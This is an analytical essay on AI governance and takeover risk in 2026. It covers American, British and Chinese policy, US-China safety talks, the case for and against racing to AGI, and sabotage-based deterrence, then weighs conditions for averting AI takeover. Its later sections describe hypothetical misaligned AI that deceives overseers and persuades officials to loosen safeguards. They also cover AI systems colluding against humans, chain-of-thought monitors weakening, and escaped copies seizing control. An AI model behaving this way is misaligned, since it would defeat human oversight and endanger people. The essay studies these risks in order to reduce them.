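The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold in that time. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and any bill that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

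Meanwhile, the White House is acting without a new law. Its "SI Force" has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach to releases. A later administration could drop such a policy much more easily than it could repeal a statute.

Britain has proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, and wants to secure it during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the agreement's four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should check how developers manage the risks; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute is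 due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December.

So far the Compact sets no threshold for which systems it covers and gives nobody the power to halt development. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. Britain has not bound its own developers first, either. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

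China already makes companies register public chatbots and assess their security, with much of the attention on political content. On 3 November, its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (November 2026). These standards are only planned, but they could eventually cover training as well as release.

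The same month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The essay is not binding, but it makes it harder to argue that Chinese leaders would dismiss the whole subject.

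### Talks between Washington and Beijing

PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported in September that each country saw the other as the problem. About a week later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up an AI safety channel. They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the two leaders also created a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November.

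Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he hoped to set up a channel for reporting risks and to exchange norms for testing models, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). The announced results were vaguer. Trump said that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, as quoted in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulations meant to suppress AI.

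The most specific result was an understanding that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, which Bessent described in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It extends a November 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the new understanding would work. Compliance would also be harder to check than the number of data centres, because an operation would formally meet the requirement even if an officer approved whatever an AI recommended.

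In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, suggests that the American and Chinese governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would bring the talks closer to the rules in the American bills. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami. As of early December, no agreement between the two governments includes a threshold or a penalty, or provides for inspectors.

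### The argument for racing

Many American politicians and AI executives think that slowing down would itself be dangerous. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reduce the case for racing to four assumptions:

1. People can build AGI soon.
2. A state that controls AGI while its rivals have none gains a decisive strategic advantage.
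3. A nation's security and prosperity depend on which state gains that advantage.
4. Some other state is racing to AGI or probably will.

Supporters of racing can also argue that slowing down to allow more time for safety research might delay a solution to alignment as well as the danger. Researchers may need more capable models to learn how to align them, and capable AI could do some of the research.

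Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a simple payoff table favouring a race to AGI leaves out how much danger racing adds, even for the winner. Such a table might give a state 3 points if neither side races, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival does, so the state gains by racing whatever its rival does. The risks they list are takeover by misaligned AGI, misuse of AGI by whoever controls it, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI. These risks rest on different assumptions, so doubting one is little reason to doubt the others. Five independent risks of 5% each would give a 23% chance of at least one catastrophe.

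If the added danger takes 1.5 points from a racing state, racing alone yields 2.5, less than the 3 it would get if both states held back. But if the rival is certain to race, racing yields 0.5 instead of 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against such a rival. However, they consider this certainty implausible and think that cooperation and carefully designed deterrence can influence what the rival does.

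The second assumption, that a state gains the advantage by controlling AGI, is the weakest if AGI is misaligned, as Ngo's argument supposes. If a state built the first AGI but couldn't control it, the AGI would gain the advantage instead. The case for racing therefore depends on alignment being likely even under great time pressure. One reply is that researchers need capable models to study. That is a reason to build such models at some point, but it doesn't show that researchers need them before a rival has them.

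### How close China is

The fourth assumption is about both what China intends and what it could do. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A training run that took three months on all of Colossus 2 would take about three and a half years at the Chinese centre. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened its limits on selling China advanced chips and on renting it computing power abroad.

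One site doesn't represent a whole country's capacity, and developers can combine several. Chinese models are also much closer to American ones than you would expect from the hardware. In December, the best open Chinese model was about three months behind the public frontier. American officials blame distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026).

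Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped narrow the gap between US and Chinese AI. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters cites an unnamed US official who said Washington sees it as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

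If the American official is right, the case for racing is weaker than it looks, because a company that depends on copying can follow closely but will struggle to overtake, and slower American progress would slow it down too. American developers could also lengthen their lead by restricting access to their best models, without speeding up their own progress. If Chinese companies owe their progress mainly to their own research, a six-month American pause could eliminate the lead in public models, although China would still need far more chips to pull ahead. A short slowdown is therefore less risky for the United States than supporters of racing suggest, but a long one that China didn't join would carry a serious risk.

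### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose a different way to stop a race. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and perhaps eventually by striking its data centres. No state would try, because each would expect this response.

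The threat works only if rivals can detect a dangerous project in time and stop it. They can see a giant data centre, but not whether the AI inside is answering customers or improving itself. If progress suddenly accelerated within one company, a rival might have only weeks to notice and decide whether to attack. Sabotage may also only delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, and Iran soon replaced them. An AI developer with a spare copy of the weights might recover even faster.

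Fear of attack could also lead states to hide or bury their data centres, which would make inspection harder. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on the threat of attack to keep the peace, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among the ways a race could end in catastrophe. The threat would be safer if states first agreed on what would provoke an attack and let inspectors show that nobody was close to provoking one. It could then give rivals a reason to accept inspection, but it wouldn't work well as a substitute for inspection.

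### Whether deregulation defeats itself

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri accepts the aim of national security but argues that abandoning safety rules doesn't achieve it. Abiri rejects the three premises this policy depends on: that a faster country gains a lasting lead, that rules slow it down considerably, and that the lead is worth more to its security than the safety it gave up.

As evidence against a lasting lead, the article cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The gap was measured by people's votes on which chatbot gave the better answer, and those votes are a poor guide to which country will automate AI research first. But the small gap in 2026 supports Abiri's general point that AI capabilities spread within months. The premise could still become true, because a lead of a few months might be decisive if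 AI research accelerated enough.

Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped to create the carmakers Tesla and BYD. This is plausible for rules that require audits and incident reports, but it can't be right about a limit on the growth of capabilities, which is meant to slow companies down. OpenAI says its own stricter safety requirements are already slowing its releases.

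Abiri's reply on security is the strongest of the three. If each country drops its safeguards to keep up with the other, neither gets ahead and both face more dangerous systems. A state that wants to avoid this may still worry about being the only one to keep its safeguards, so the article makes a better case for common rules than for unilateral ones.

### Active conflict as the default

All these proposals treat the failure to cooperate as the problem. The commenter on *AGI safety from first principles* who expected people to enlist AGIs against their human rivals goes further and writes that "you can rely on a high level of active conflict", with each side assuming that the other would strike first if it didn't. A misaligned AGI could let the two sides fight and then deal with the survivors, perhaps using the strategy software they had installed themselves.

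Events in 2026 support a milder version of this. The United States is trying to hold back Chinese AI while negotiating with China about safety, and Bessent says a technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. A government that expects such attacks will want capable AI to defend its networks, and that AI will need broad access and the freedom to act faster than a person could approve its actions.

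Rivals who expect to fight can agree on limits that protect them both. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty limiting nuclear arms in 1972, while they were on opposite sides of the Vietnam War. Each could check the other's compliance by counting its missile silos from space. The United States and China can count each other's large data centres in much the same way, but neither can see how much autonomy the other's military has given its AI systems.

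## How the four conditions affect one another

Companies and governments will find it easier to agree on limits for AI if they have more time, better evidence and fewer parties to satisfy. *AGI safety from first principles* therefore calls coordination "very dependent" on the other three conditions. Ngo also expects competition to loosen the limits on deployment, so coordination in turn affects how constrained deployment is.

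### How one condition changes another

Slower AI progress gives negotiators more time to reach an agreement. They have to notice a danger, agree on what it is, write rules and find a way to check compliance, and most of these steps cannot start until the previous one ends. If AI changes a great deal before the rules take effect, they may cover the wrong systems. An agreement that slows progress also gives its members more time to negotiate the next one. If an agreement fails, the race speeds up and leaves less time for another attempt.

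Transparency supplies evidence that can persuade rivals. A company that thinks fast work is fairly safe may ignore a competitor's warning about a hidden plan in an AI model, because the competitor would gain if the company slowed down. A test that exposed the same plan in the company's own model would be harder to dismiss. Visible accidents can also persuade people, and they take less expertise to understand. But they can make coordination harder too. If AI advisers misled ministers, or autonomous weapons attacked a city by mistake, the damage might destroy the trust and institutions needed for a response. Successful limits on deployment also have a drawback, because they prevent the accidents that would have shown people why the limits were necessary.

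Limits on deployment are harder to keep when there are more developers. If each of ten developers has a 95% chance of getting through a year without a serious containment failure, and their failures are unrelated, there is only about a 60% chance that none of them fails that year. One careless developer could undo the work of several careful ones, and Ngo expects governments, companies and nonprofits to differ in how seriously they take safety and how well they can carry out limits.

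Once AI does much of the research, faster progress reduces what outsiders can see. A developer's best model may then be worth more inside the company than on sale, because chips used to serve customers can't be used to develop the next model. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, imagined an extreme version, a kind of cold war in which most of the world's best AI research is not for sale. Governments without inspectors inside the laboratories would be negotiating about models that were already out of date.

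Some improvements to AI models weaken several conditions at once. Better pretraining lets models do more reasoning without writing it down, so their chains of thought reveal less. The monitors that enforce limits on agents rely partly on those chains of thought, so the limits get weaker too. Rival developers also have less evidence to show each other. Meanwhile, the better model speeds up research. This could all happen without any developer deciding to be less careful.

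### The time left to change course

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) that the date to worry about is the point of no return, when people trying to reduce the danger lose most of their ability to do so. That point could come years before any AI takes control. In one of his examples, AI is very capable only at persuasion, but it has made politics so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously.

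Economic growth may give no warning that this point is near. Kokotajlo notes that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but growth in world output did not accelerate sharply until around 1850. AI could likewise gain political power before it transformed the economy. A system that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace most workers, but a political faction might still pay for its advice. Persuading a government to keep ignoring a few worried researchers might also take very little time compared with the years needed to build factories and robots.

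*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* therefore proposes judging a takeoff by what happens before the point of no return. A takeoff counts as slower if there are smaller failures to learn from, if many people are worried, if the important AI systems differ from each other, and if many projects share the lead. How strange the world has become also matters, because plans made for today's world may not fit a very different one. Ngo would put several of these factors under transparency or coordination, so Kokotajlo's version of speed already includes parts of the other conditions.

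A critic objected that a point of no return depends on what people can do. A strong net can catch a faster ball than a weak one can, so the point at which it is too late to catch a falling ball depends on the net. Kokotajlo agreed, though he thought most readers already understood this. This is why Ngo's other conditions matter even when progress is fast. A government that already has inspectors, a working shutdown system and an agreement with its rivals can still act when an unprepared government could not.

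### Whether a strong condition can make up for a weak one

One model of AI risk treats success as earning 100 points through technical alignment, careful deployment decisions and coordination. Getting 90 points from one source and 5 from each of the others would be as good as getting about a third from each. In one of its scenarios, the United States and China can both release AGI but know that doing so would be catastrophic. Neither releases it for decades, even though they have no agreement, so good judgement makes up for poor coordination.

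Ngo's four conditions contribute in different ways, so their effects can't simply be added together. Extra time helps only if people use it, and reading an AI's plan helps only if somebody can stop the AI. With perfect transparency but no limits on deployment, people might see a takeover happening and be unable to prevent it.

Sam Clarke and Samuel Martin's 2021 work gives a better idea of which conditions can replace each other. They sorted seven takeover stories by how suddenly AI improves, whether one AI or many take over, and the kind of misalignment. In a second analysis, Martin, with Clarke's help, compared the decisions people make in each story, the competitive pressure on them, the abilities the AI needs and how easily developers can fix its misbehaviour.

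In scenarios where AI progress is fast, an AI has to seize power from a very weak starting position, but people's failure to stop it is easy to explain because they have no time to respond. In scenarios where progress is slow, people give AI much of its power. Their behaviour is harder to explain because they keep doing this for years, often despite warnings, and the usual explanation is strong competition. Slow progress and good coordination can therefore each partly make up for a lack of the other, but slow progress alone is not enough to keep humans in control.

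Clarke and Martin's work also gives a reason to think that a moderate improvement can be worse than none. There is no disaster if developers can fix every fault as it appears, and if they can't fix any, repeated accidents may persuade people to stop. The most dangerous case may be when fixes work on weaker systems and then fail on stronger ones, after people have grown confident and handed over more power. Transparency tools that caught clumsy deception but missed careful deception could have this effect.

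These considerations apply differently to the two kinds of disaster, the gradual takeover and the sudden breakthrough.

Suppose first that progress is fast but AI systems are transparent. AI goes from human level to superintelligence within months, but its developer can read its plans and shut it down if it is plotting something. The economy has little time to become dependent on AI, so a gradual takeover is less likely. A takeover through a breakthrough is still possible, because transparency protects people only from the systems that somebody examines and is willing to stop. Kokotajlo gives the example of a superhuman AI that is still confined but that nobody knows how to align. Other developers are about to build their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. People understand the problem but have already passed the point of no return, even if the conquest takes years.

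If progress is slow but nobody coordinates, the main danger is a gradual takeover. People may have decades to study the problem, but each company and state still has a reason to keep automating. In another of Kokotajlo's examples, fairly weak AI systems make so much money that political opposition defeats every attempt to slow development or keep AI out of positions of power.

One project might pull away from the others late in an otherwise gradual takeoff. Suppose AI eventually makes technology advance a hundred times faster. A one-year lead would then be equivalent to a century's lead today. If rivals could also copy ideas a hundred times faster, getting a year ahead would be as hard as getting a century ahead is now. But copying would probably speed up by less than that, because ideas spread through people and institutions, which AI can speed up less than its own development.

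Tight limits on an opaque AI mostly prevent a gradual takeover while they last, but a single failure could still let the AI break through them with little warning. In an extreme case, regulation keeps AI out of almost the whole economy until a misaligned AGI suddenly takes control. Most people would have seen nothing in daily life to suggest how capable it had become.

Officials might also remove the limits themselves. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* describes a scenario in which an AGI costs $10,000 per hour of thought and works under various restrictions. The AGI may overcome opposition by convincing the government that certain safeguards are enough. Officials who can't tell what the AI intends have to judge it by its arguments and its record, and a patient AI would make sure both were good. If they then gave it more work, a gradual takeover would become possible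 again.

Preparing for only one kind of disaster would be hard to justify. In a survey that Clarke helped run, researchers in AI safety and governance estimated how likely various scenarios would be to be the cause if AI led to an existential catastrophe. On average, they gave 16% to a single superintelligence taking over, 16% to Christiano's influence-seeking systems and 18% to his milder scenario, in which AI optimises whatever society can measure. Most of the rest went to war, misuse and other scenarios.

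### Why multiplying the chances misleads

Multiplying the four conditions' chances of failing gives a sound estimate of the risk of takeover only if the failures are independent. Suppose each condition has a 50% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all four fail together with probability 0.5⁴, or about 6%. But if one cause, such as an intense race, makes all four fail or hold together, the probability is 50%.

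Takeover might also happen if only some of the four conditions fail. The table shows how the answer changes with the number of failures required.

| Failures needed for a takeover | If failures are independent | If all four fail or hold together |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 6% | 50% |
| At least three | 31% | 50% |
| At least two | 69% | 50% |
| Any one | 94% | 50% |

Compared with independent failures, a common cause of failure makes takeover eight times as likely if all four conditions have to fail, but about half as likely if one failure is enough. Treating the failures as independent could therefore make an estimate of the risk far too low in the first case and far too high in the second.

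Multiplying the four conditions' chances of failure gives the chance that all four fail, provided each number assumes that the earlier conditions have already failed. For example, speed might have a 50% chance of failing, followed by 80% for transparency, 80% for constrained deployment and 90% for coordination. The chance that all four fail is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 29%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. The calculation also simplifies by treating each condition as either holding or failing. In practice, a monitor that works for six months may be enough if developers can replace it in five, but not if they need a year.

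### What the list leaves out

Ngo did not claim his list was complete. Three other conditions that might belong on it are whether AI systems would collude with one another, whether trustworthy AI would defend us, and whether attack is easier than defence.

Adam Gleave asked whether AI systems with different goals would collude against humans. If they wouldn't, people could have them watch each other, and any AI that planned a takeover would risk exposure by the rest. *What misalignment looks like as capabilities scale* argues that collusion would rule out this kind of supervision, which one reader found one of the paper's least convincing parts. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* is more pessimistic and argues that it is unnatural to expect AI systems to cooperate with us but not with each other.

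The attack on Hugging Face is only weak evidence for this, because nearly all the agents were copies of one model and had much the same goals. Systems with different goals would have to agree on how to divide what they gained and rely on each other to keep the bargain, and any of them might do better by reporting the plot.

Humans could lose even if the AI systems failed to agree with one another. Kokotajlo points out that European empires conquered much of the world while fighting each other, and that misaligned AI systems would share an interest in neutralising the people who called for more safeguards. Even AI systems loyal to their own countries could be dangerous if they misjudged their chances of winning and committed themselves to wars that nobody could call off.

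Ngo's four conditions omit cooperation among AI systems, which should be a fifth. AI systems can cooperate closely even when humans coordinate poorly, and the other conditions don't determine whether they will. Developers can make collusion harder by isolating agents and reading their messages, but much also depends on the systems' goals and how similar the systems are. Such cooperation has become a research subject since Ngo wrote, and Gleave was one of 44 people who wrote *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

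Trustworthy AI could help defend people against misaligned AI. *The polarity problem* compares the safety of having one AGI with that of having several, and initially assumes that each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If there are ten and their chances are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one is aligned, but only one chance in ten billion that all of them are. If their developers all used the same flawed methods, building ten instead of one might hardly raise the chance of getting an aligned AGI.

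Defensive AI doesn't need to be a separate condition. The third step of Ngo's argument, which concerns AI systems' goals, already covers how many systems are aligned. People also have to know which systems to trust, which depends on transparency. If they couldn't distinguish an aligned AI from the others, they might leave it switched off during the crisis. They also have to give the systems they trust enough computers and authority to be useful, which is a decision about deployment.

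The balance between attack and defence also affects whether one aligned AGI among ten would be enough. If one attacker can do more damage than nine defenders can prevent, each additional AGI makes the world more dangerous, but if defenders can usually stop an attack, several aligned systems might contain a misaligned one. The balance probably differs from field to field. An engineered virus could spread widely before anyone made a vaccine, whereas a software company that finds a flaw first can fix it before anyone exploits it.

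Kokotajlo wrote in 2020 that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe but none could speed up world economic growth. That suggests destruction is easier than construction, though an AI that wanted to rule the world would also need to keep its power stations running. Martin adds that a fairly narrow AI might take control through exceptional skill at one thing, such as manipulation or hacking, if society had a serious enough weakness to exploit.

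The balance of attack and defence is a sixth condition, because it determines how strong the others need to be. If one escaped copy could take control, limits on deployment would have to work almost every time. People could survive several escapes and learn from them if defence were much easier than attack. They can shift the balance towards defence by repairing software, storing protective equipment and preparing to make vaccines quickly. A slower takeoff would give them more time to do this.
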